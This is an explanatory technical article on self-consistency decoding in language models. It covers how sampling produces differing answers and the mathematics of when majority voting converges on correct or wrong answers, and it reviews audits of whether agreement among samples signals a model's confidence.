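# What agreement among a language model's sampled answers shows, and what majority voting hides

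## How a model comes to give several answers, and how voting picks one

Self-consistency decoding puts the same question to a large language model many times and returns the most common answer. The model writes out its reasoning afresh on each attempt before giving an answer. Most researchers call this majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. The method suits questions whose answers are short and easy to match across attempts, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The count also gives the share of attempts that produced the winning answer, and people often take a high share as a sign of the model's confidence in its answer. Whether they are right depends first on why the answers differ.

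### Where the different answers come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and everything written so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The next token can then be chosen in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the software appends the token to the text and repeats the process, often for thousands of tokens.

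A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the usual formula, where $u_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and $T$ is the temperature:

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature makes them more even, while a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely token. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Engineers often also exclude unlikely tokens by sampling only from the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold (top-p).

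Sampling a different token can change a model's final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics question in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, had to calculate an acceleration. The model had set up an equation whose result is 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but for the first digit of that result it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%. Greedy decoding picks 9 and leads to the wrong answer, 9.8, while sampling at temperature 1 picks 8 about three times in ten. The odds in favor of 9 over 8 are about 1.9 to 1 at that temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to about 3.5 to 1, and doubling it lowers them to about 1.4 to 1.

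Each token affects every token after it, so a single draw can change the rest of the chain. To measure this, Bigelow and colleagues took a greedy chain, swapped in each alternative token that had at least a 5% probability at its position, let the model finish the text 30 times from there, and tallied the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, led the tally until the 34th token. There the model wrote the name Mia Sara, and from then on nearly all the final answers were Mia Sara. An estimate of the model's certainty would be roughly 40% if taken from the first token of that chain and nearly 100% if taken from the last.

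Most tokens affect the answer less, and many change only the wording. Their statistical test found at least one abrupt shift in 27% of the chains on grade-school mathematics problems and in 43% of those on a general knowledge exam, with 30 questions in each set. Some of the forks fell in unexpected places. On a word problem about energy consumption, the outcome depended on whether the next token was an open bracket or the word "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports a similar case from a small Llama model. After "There are 4 friends", the most likely token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the host of the birthday party. An intervention that damped the model's preference for frequent tokens made "invited" the most likely token, and the solution then counted the host. This compares two greedy runs, not two samples, but the mechanism is the same. Evidence from harder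 problems suggests that forks cluster around key reasoning steps. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches a chain at points chosen by a measure of model confidence, and on competition problems 83% of those points fell inside a key reasoning step or right after one.

So one run of the model on a question, called a sample, consists of a random chain and a final answer that comes with it. Many chains lead to the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the chains $r$ that end in an answer $a$ gives the probability of that answer for the question $x$:

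$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

These probabilities, taken over all possible answers, make up the answer distribution, and each sample's final answer is a random draw from it. The distribution depends on the model, prompt and temperature. Its most likely answer can differ from the one at the end of the most likely chain. For example, if one chain has a probability of 0.2 and ends in 40, while eight others have 0.1 each and all end in 25, the most likely chain gives 40, but a sample will end in 25 four times out of five. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) builds on this difference and argues that methods which favour individually likely texts have the wrong target, because what matters for reasoning is how many plausible chains support an answer.

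The randomness is large enough to change benchmark scores. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports running a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 64 times on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. The mean score was 69.2%, but the third run scored 56.7% (17 problems) and the seventh scored 80.0% (24 problems).

### Sampling, extracting and counting

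Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed to put this variation to use. Their procedure starts with a prompt that contains a few worked examples, so that the model reasons step by step before it answers. The software then draws a number of samples independently, 40 in their main experiments. From each it extracts the final answer, for arithmetic the first number after the words "The answer is". Finally it counts. With $m$ samples whose answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

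$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The chains themselves play no further part. In the terms of the previous formula, the count estimates the answer distribution and the vote picks its apparent peak; with a single sample, as *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes, the method reduces to ordinary sampling.

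Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the most frequent answer is a good one because different correct ways of reasoning about a hard problem lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes lead to different ones. In one of their examples, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 under greedy decoding, having subtracted only the first 20 miles. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25, so both counted as votes for the correct answer. But mistakes might not always lead to different answers. Forgetting the last 15 miles is easy, and any number of chains could do so and produce the same wrong answer, 40.

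Voting made the models of 2022 much more accurate. PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model gave nearly all of its chains similar probabilities. They took this as a sign that those probabilities do not separate good solutions from bad ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was markedly higher, though, on questions where the samples agreed more.

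These gains came from older models, and newer models make fewer errors that voting can correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that with recent models the improvement levels off after a few samples and in some configurations reverses at high sample counts. It attributes the reversal to noise on problems the model had already solved. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how voting works, because more independent samples make the vote more stable. A real decline would suggest that the model's most likely answer is wrong on some questions.

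The count also depends on which answers are treated as the same. Xiao and Zhu point out that a strict comparison of text treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different, so scripts usually convert answers to a standard form first. No such script exists for longer answers. *PoTRE* (2026) describes a typical compromise. It uses exact matching for benchmarks with structured answers. For free-form finance questions, a second model reads the 8 or 16 candidates and decides which answer is the most common in substance. The measured agreement then depends partly on the second model's judgment.

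### Measuring ten samples

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, giving A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. The correct answer is B. Researchers describe such a result with a few different measures, and which one a paper reports matters a good deal.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of samples that give the most frequent answer | 0.5 |
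| Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) | Probability that one sample is correct | 0.3 |
| Coverage (pass@k) | Probability that at least one of k samples is correct | 1 for all ten |
| Vote accuracy (maj@k or cons@k) | Probability that the most frequent of k answers is correct | This vote fails |
| Entropy | Spread of the answers, $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$ | 1.69 bits |

The vote returns A, which is wrong, even though three of the ten samples gave the correct answer, B. The question would still be a success under coverage, but only someone who already knows the answer or has a program to check it could pick out B. When $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate of coverage for a smaller number of samples, $k$, is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Here that gives 0.53 for two samples and 0.92 for five.

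Entropy depends on every answer's share of the votes, not just the winner's. It is zero when all the samples agree and 2 bits when four answers are equally common. If the five votes against A had all gone to B, agreement would still be 0.5, but the entropy would fall to 1 bit.

Ten samples give only rough estimates of these probabilities. If the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, B would still come first outright in about 18% of fresh batches of ten. Vote accuracy is an average over such batches, so one failed vote is weak evidence about it.

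Unlike the other measures, agreement and entropy need no answer key. They are attractive as signs of confidence because anyone can compute them on a question that nobody has solved. Their weakness is that they don't depend on which answer is correct. If A had been correct, the vote would have succeeded and single-sample accuracy would have been 0.5, but agreement and entropy would have been the same.

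### Training against a checker

Since 2024 a new kind of training has acted directly on the answer distribution. *Tulu 3* (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers questions with known solutions, and a program checks each answer. A correct answer gets a fixed reward and a wrong one gets nothing, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Because no human rater or learned model of human preferences is involved, the method works only on tasks where a program can tell right from wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training system draws 16 samples for each question at temperature 1. It scores each sample by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each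 correct sample scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the tokens in the correct samples more likely and those in the wrong samples less likely. If all 16 get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The program checks only the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. With this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting raised accuracy further, to 86.7%. The gain from voting means that the model's samples still disagreed on some problems, although how RLVR changes the overall spread of answers is disputed.

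### Belief or narrowed output

Agreement among samples does not by itself show that a model believes its answer. Wang and colleagues suggest reading low agreement as a sign that the model "has low confidence", and Bigelow and colleagues interpret the certainty of the output as the degree of the model's belief. But at temperature zero, the ten samples above would become ten copies of one chain, with an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. The model's weights would be unchanged, and nobody would say that it had become more convinced. Training that rewards only final answers might narrow the output in a similar way by changing the weights, or it might make the model better informed, and counting answers cannot distinguish the two. When the samples agree, the model may hold a belief, which would also show in its answers to related questions, or its output may have narrowed for another reason.

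## What the mathematics of voting guarantees

With enough samples, a vote on one question almost always returns the answer the model is most likely to give. This holds whether that answer is right or wrong, and more samples only make the result more stable. A short proof shows this, along with how many samples a vote may need.

### Convergence on the likeliest answer

Each final answer is a random draw from the answer distribution. The draws are independent, like repeated rolls of a loaded die, because no sample has access to the others. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) lists a few set-ups that can break this independence, such as serving software that reuses hidden state between calls, or feedback from one call to the next. Ordinary self-consistency has no feedback, and the standard analysis assumes the software keeps the calls separate.

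Let $a^*$ be the likeliest answer, and let $\gamma$ be the margin between its probability and that of the second likeliest. Pick any rival answer and score each sample +1 if it gives $a^*$, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 if it gives anything else. The total score is the lead of $a^*$ over that rival. Each sample adds at least $\gamma$ on average, so after $K$ samples the expected lead is at least $K\gamma$, while the typical random error grows only with the square root of $K$. The rival can draw level only if the total falls short of its expected value by $K\gamma$ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than $\exp(-K\gamma^2/2)$. There are $|A| - 1$ rivals, where $|A|$ is the number of possible answers, and the chance that at least one of them catches up is at most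 the sum of their separate chances. This gives

$$P(\text{the vote returns } a^*) \;\ge\; 1 - (|A| - 1)\exp(-K\gamma^2/2)$$

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound in this form for a related method and notes that the same proof covers self-consistency.

For a question with four possible answers and a margin of 0.05, the bound reaches 95% when $3\exp(-0.00125K) \le 0.05$. This requires $K \ge \ln 60 / 0.00125$, or about 3,300 samples. Fewer samples can be enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case and the sum over rivals counts some failures twice. If the four probabilities are 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, a normal approximation suggests that about 800 samples are enough.

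The margin affects the number of samples needed far more than the number of possible answers does. The requirement is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts it from about 3,300 samples to about 205. With 40 samples, the number Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of returning the most likely answer only when the margin is at least 0.45. When the top two answers have similar probabilities, a vote of that size can easily return the second most likely one.

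Some systems save computation by sampling until one answer is clearly ahead. *Best-of-∞* (2025) gives a version of the proof for these systems. For any desired probability below 1, there is a number of samples after which, with at least that probability, the leading answer is the model's most likely answer and stays in the lead. *Best-of-∞* calls this the "true majority answer", where "true" means most likely under the model's distribution, so the answer may still be factually wrong.

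### The truth margin

The margin $\gamma$ separates the top two answers whichever of them is correct, so it cannot be negative. Whether voting helps depends on the truth margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong answer. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, write it as

$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $\kappa$ is the fraction of the wrong answers that fall on the most popular one. The formula treats right and wrong answers differently because all correct samples support the same answer, whereas wrong samples can outvote them only by coinciding too. If $\Delta$ is positive, the correct answer is the likeliest, and the bound above applies to it with $\gamma = \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is negative, the chance that the correct answer finishes ahead of its strongest rival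 is at most $\exp(-K\Delta^2/2)$, so extra samples drive vote accuracy toward zero.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and each of fourteen wrong answers with probability 0.05. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but the truth margin is +0.25, so the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The bound guarantees 95% accuracy with about 180 samples. Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the rest are rare. A single sample is more likely to be correct than before, but the truth margin is −0.05, so the vote's accuracy approaches 0%.

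Solving $\Delta > 0$ for $p$ gives the accuracy the model needs on a question, $p > \kappa/(1+\kappa)$. If all its errors give the same wrong answer, it must be right more than half the time. If three quarters of its errors coincide, as in the example with 0.45, it needs about 43%. If its errors are spread evenly over fourteen answers, it needs just under 7%. This condition underlies Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that mistakes lead to different answers. The hypothesis does not have to hold perfectly, but errors must scatter enough for the correct answer to get the most votes at the model's accuracy on that question. Multiple-choice formats limit this scatter. With four options, only three are wrong, so $\kappa$ is at least 1/3.

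Shen and Yao point out that taking more samples cannot change the sign of the truth margin, since each new sample comes from the same distribution. Changing the prompt or the sampling method can change that distribution, so their conclusion that only a change of model can change the sign is too strong. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which the sampling method matters. A model has to write two letters, and the correct answer is AB. It prefers A for the first letter and B for the second, each with a probability of about 0.6. If the random noise is fresh for each letter, as in ordinary sampling, AB has a probability of 0.36, more than any other pair. If both letters share one random draw, a draw that strongly favors A does so for both letters. The probability of AB then falls to 0.20, while AA and BB rise to 0.40 each. The model's scores for the letters are the same in both cases, but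 voting tends to the correct answer in the first and to a wrong answer in the second. The most likely answer therefore depends on both the model and how it is sampled, which complicates any attempt to read that answer as the model's belief.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, found what looks like a negative truth margin on a real problem. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and voted over up to 30 samples. Accuracy on problems 1 and 5 rose with the number of samples and then leveled off. On problem 3, where the correct answer is 4, accuracy kept falling because the model answered 2 more often than 4. The evidence is thin, with five trials per problem, and a solution counted as correct only if human experts also approved its reasoning. But the decline on problem 3 is what the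 theory predicts when a wrong answer is the most likely one.

### A test with both kinds of question

Benchmark scores average over many questions, so they can hide opposite effects on different questions. A hypothetical test has 100 questions. On 55 of them, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 and one wrong answer with probability 0.40. On the other 45, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and the most likely wrong answer has probability 0.30. The remaining probability is spread over so many answers that none of them can win a vote. The table shows approximate accuracy as the number of samples per question grows.

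| Samples per question | The 55 questions | The 45 questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| 40 | 36% | 78% | 55% |
| 100 | 28% | 89% | 55% |
| 400 | 12% | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 100% | 47% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 45% |

In the limit, voting raises average accuracy from 37% to 45%, but accuracy on the 55 questions falls from 35% to zero. At 40 samples, voting has already eliminated the scattered answers on every question but has not yet separated the correct answer from its close rival on the 55. Average accuracy therefore peaks at about 55% and then declines. An engineer who tried up to 100 samples would see a gain of 18 points and might well decide to draw more. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly warns that if most of the questions used to choose the number of samples have a positive margin, drawing more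 samples can seem to help everywhere even though accuracy falls on a minority of questions.

This mechanism could also explain the decline at high sample counts in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, which that paper put down to noise. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derived the pattern for a mixture of easy and hard questions, on which accuracy can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) there is a complete account for questions with two possible answers. Let $q$ be the probability that one sample is correct and $M_K$ the probability that a majority of $K$ samples is correct, where $K$ is odd. Adding two more samples changes the latter by

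$$M_{K+2} - M_K = (2q-1)\,\binom{K}{h}\,\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{h}, \qquad h = \frac{K+1}{2}$$

Adding two samples can reverse a majority only if it leads by one vote, and the formula gives the net effect of such reversals. Its first factor, $2q-1$, makes that effect positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when $q$ is below it, so the result for each question moves in only one direction as samples are added. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when $q$ is near one half, so the results for those questions keep changing after the others have settled.

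For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of 60 questions and 30% of the time on each of 40 others. Under majority voting, its average accuracy is 60% with one sample, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five, then declines from seven samples on. In the limit, the model is certain to be right on the first 60 questions and certain to be wrong on the other 40, so its average accuracy is 60% again. Someone who compared only this limit with the single-sample accuracy would wrongly conclude that voting had changed nothing.

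Real tests also contain both kinds of question. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a model made yes-or-no grading decisions. Its estimated accuracy was below one half on 19.8% of them, and voting lowered its accuracy on those.

### The jury theorem and correlated votes

Writers on voting often appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the modern version, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states, an odd number of jurors vote independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with every pair of jurors added and approaches 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three jurors and about 98% of the time with 101. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound for the majority's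 accuracy, $1 - \exp(-2n(p-\tfrac12)^2)$ for $n$ jurors who are each right with probability $p$. If $p$ is below one half, the same argument shows that the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as jurors are added.

On a single question, a model's samples meet some of these conditions better than any human jury could, because they are independent and all have exactly the same chance of being correct. When there are more than two possible answers, they don't even need to be right more than half the time, as the example with 0.30 showed. But nothing guarantees that the model is reliable on the question at hand. The theorem depends on the model's accuracy on each question, which can't be determined from an average, such as 70% accuracy on a test.

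Two models can both score 70% on a test of yes-or-no questions but respond differently to voting. If one model has a 0.70 probability of being right on every question, voting over three samples raises its accuracy to 78.4%, and enough samples bring it as close to 100% as desired. If the other is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 70% however many samples are taken. Both models' samples are independent on any given question, but whether the second model's first sample is correct reveals whether all its other samples on that question are correct.

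So there are two ways to ask whether samples are independent, and they have different answers. For a fixed question, knowing that one sample is correct does not change the probability that the next one is. For a question picked at random from a test, it does, because a correct sample suggests that the question is one the model tends to get right. Liu expresses this as a correlation. If $Q$ is the probability of a correct sample on a randomly picked question and $\mu$ is its average over the test, the correlation between the correctness of two samples on the same question is

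$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

It is 0 for the first model above and 1 for the second. Shen and Yao's abstract describes errors as correlated across repeated samples, while their proofs treat those samples as independent given the question. These are compatible because errors that are independent for a fixed question can still be correlated when the question varies.

Correlation limits how much averaging can achieve. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the standard formula for the variance of the share of correct votes among $K$ votes:

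$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{K}\,\bigl(1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The variance of the share of correct votes approaches zero as $K$ grows if $\rho = 0$, but if $\rho$ is positive, it never falls below $\mu(1-\mu)\rho$, which for repeated samples equals $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of yes-or-no questions and 0.10 on the other 20%. Its average accuracy is again 70%, and $\rho$ is about 0.43. The variance is 0.21 for a single vote, 0.102 for ten votes and 0.09 in the limit. Voting removes the 0.12 that comes from differences between samples on the same question, but not the 0.09 that comes from differences between questions. Vote accuracy tends to 80%, the share of questions that the model usually gets right.

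Majority voting removes variance, which is the difference between samples on the same question, but it doesn't remove bias, which is the model's steady tendency to favor a wrong answer. How much of current models' error comes from each has to be measured.

However, voting can do harm even when the correlation is low. In the test with 55 and 45 questions, single-sample accuracy is either 0.35 or 0.40, so close that $\rho$ is only about 0.003, yet voting lowers accuracy on 55 of the questions. The effect of voting depends on which side of the threshold each question falls, which can't be determined from the average accuracy or the correlation. For questions with two answers, Liu calculates how narrowly these two values together constrain the accuracy of a vote. If average accuracy is 50% and $\rho$ is 0.1, they determine the accuracy of a three-sample vote to within 4.5 percentage points, but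 the accuracy as the number of samples grows without bound could lie anywhere in a range 90 points wide.

Votes by different models have the same problem. Two models that never see each other's answers are independent on any fixed question, but they may have learned from similar data and find the same questions hard or make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated that the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than the jury theorem predicts for independent judges. Under the variance formula above, nine votes with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair are worth about 2.1 independent ones.

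Adding a second model can change the truth margin, which drawing more samples from the first cannot do. If one model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, a second model might give the same two answers with probabilities 0.50 and 0.20. An equal mix of the two gives them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.325, so the vote now tends to the correct answer. A second model that also gave that wrong answer more often than the correct one would not help. Letting the models read each other's answers before they vote creates another problem, because their votes can then depend on each other even on a single question.

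### What the count deletes

A vote returns a single answer and doesn't show how close the other answers were to it in probability. For example, the most likely answer might have a probability of 0.95 in one distribution, 0.45 in a second and 0.10 in a third. In the first, the only other answer has a probability of 0.05. In the second, the next most likely answer has 0.40, and in the third, eighteen other answers have 0.05 each. With enough samples, the vote returns the most likely answer almost every time in all three cases.

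A stable winner is easy to confuse with agreement among the samples. As the number of samples grows, the probability that a repeated vote would return the same winner approaches 1, but agreement settles at 0.95, 0.45 or 0.10. In the third case, an engineer could be almost certain of the winner even though nine out of ten samples give a different answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* notes that high statistical confidence in a vote shows only that the system has found the model's most likely answer, not that this answer is correct.

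Readers cannot calculate the margin from the winning answer and its agreement alone. With an agreement of 0.45, the margin is 0.05 if one rival answer has 0.40, but 0.40 if eleven rivals have 0.05 each.

The losing answers can include the correct one. On each of the 55 questions where voting lowered accuracy in the test above, ten samples have about a 99% chance of including the correct answer at least once, but drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to discard it.

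Majority voting also discards the reasoning chains. Yang and colleagues write that voting compresses reasoning into "context-free answer counts". A chain with a sound derivation and a chain with an arithmetic error each get one vote, and two chains that reach the same answer from incompatible assumptions count as agreeing. If sixty chains misread a condition in the same way and forty read it correctly, the wrong answer wins 60 to 40, and the count doesn't show where the two groups diverged.

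## What audits of repeated sampling find

Researchers audit agreement as a sign of confidence by sampling a model many times on each of a set of questions with known answers and checking whether answers with more agreement are correct more often. In most audits they are, but the relationship is often weak. The error rate among answers with high agreement ranges from about 6% on one set of tests to about 50% on another.

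### The case for agreement as confidence

The best evidence in favor comes from *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025). They tested eleven models from early 2024 or before, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, on nine sets of reasoning problems. For each question they drew 40 samples at temperature 0.4, took the most common answer, and treated its agreement as the probability that it was correct. They also tried scoring by the entropy of the answers, rescaled so that 1 means complete agreement, and by the lead of the top answer over the runner-up. In the earlier example of ten samples, with five votes for A and three for B, agreement is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2.

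They graded each method by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence $c_j$ in an answer and the outcome $y_j$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - y_j)^2$$

A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better and confident errors raise the score a lot.

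On all eleven models, agreement had a better average score than the methods that did not compare samples. The entropy and the lead did too, and on four of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at least one of them scored slightly better than agreement. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.119 (lower is better), against 0.154 when the model described its confidence in words. For LLaMA-70B, agreement scored 0.154, against 0.252 for the probability the model had assigned to its own text. In tests with GPT-3.5, three to five samples already gave much more reliable estimates than one, and the improvement leveled off after 15 to 20.

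But they also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the score for agreement worse, from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo-7B. Most people use instruction-tuned models.

Brier scores are hard to compare between models because they also depend on how often each model is right. If a model is right 90% of the time, assigning a confidence of 0.9 to every answer scores 0.09 without using any samples. At 50% accuracy, the best constant confidence scores 0.25. Lyu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely, but part of that improvement may come from fewer errors. Their comparison of methods on the same model doesn't have this problem.

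### How much the samples disagree

Results are less favorable on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in April 2025. Each participant drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Only one condition included an instruction to reason step by step. The ranges in the table cover three groups of participants who used the same model.

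| Model | GPQA: mean agreement | GPQA: vote accuracy | GPQA: correlation | AIME: mean agreement | AIME: vote accuracy | AIME: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.46–0.58 | 24–36% | 0.52–0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

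On GPQA Diamond, 38 to 45 of the 50 samples typically gave the same answer, while on AIME only about 20 to 30 did. These counts are not directly comparable because GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so agreement can't fall below 25%, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that is guessing rarely repeats an answer.

Ding calculated twelve Spearman rank correlations between a question's agreement and whether the vote was right. All were positive, from 0.20 to 0.59. They look a little weaker than they are, because a Spearman correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If half the votes are right, the maximum is about 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalyzed Ding's data using AUROC, which is easier to interpret. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct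 vote has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, and chance would give 0.5. They report values from 0.61 to 0.85, so agreement is informative but far from decisive.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most on GPQA Diamond but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Its agreement reached 0.8 on 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement votes were wrong. Keeping only those votes would have barely lowered its error rate, which was 52% over all the questions. This filter worked better for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompts, where high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time and the remaining answers, by subtraction, about 62% of the time. Step-by-step prompting raised single-sample accuracy by about 7 percentage points on both benchmarks, but its effect on the correlation was uncertain on GPQA Diamond and close to zero on AIME.

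Two other measures of confidence did not clearly improve on agreement. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be noise.

A newer audit shows how much the error rate depends on the test. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 (a 2026 model) and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial reports. Instead of only resampling, they altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They then scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those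 cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

About 90% of all the answers were consistent, so if consistency had been unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been among them. The actual share was 60%. The error rate was 5.8% among consistent answers and 34% among inconsistent ones. Consistency was therefore a useful signal, although discarding the inconsistent answers would have left most of the errors in place.

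Both audits used a threshold of 0.8, but the error rate above it was 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and 5.8% for the newer models on finance questions. The audits used different scores, but most of the gap in error rates probably reflects the models' overall accuracy. Even when 90% of a model's samples agree, estimating the probability that the answer is correct requires labeled questions of a similar kind.

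### How far to trust the coursework data

Ding's sample is unusually large, but how it was collected limits what it can show. The participants took the same course and may have shared code. They wrote their own prompts, and no one recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding also chose the main statistical comparisons after earlier analyses of the data. Zhang, Tang and colleagues add that the released files for individual runs don't include temperature or other sampling settings.

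Missing version records matter because providers can change a model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rule-application questions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same name.

To check for this, Ding repeated part of the study on 48 GPQA questions with recorded model versions, a single prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and majority voting was 48% accurate for both models. This supports the claim that the larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. There was much weaker support for the finding that the larger model's agreement was a worse guide to correctness. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1 mini, a difference that could easily be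 due to chance.

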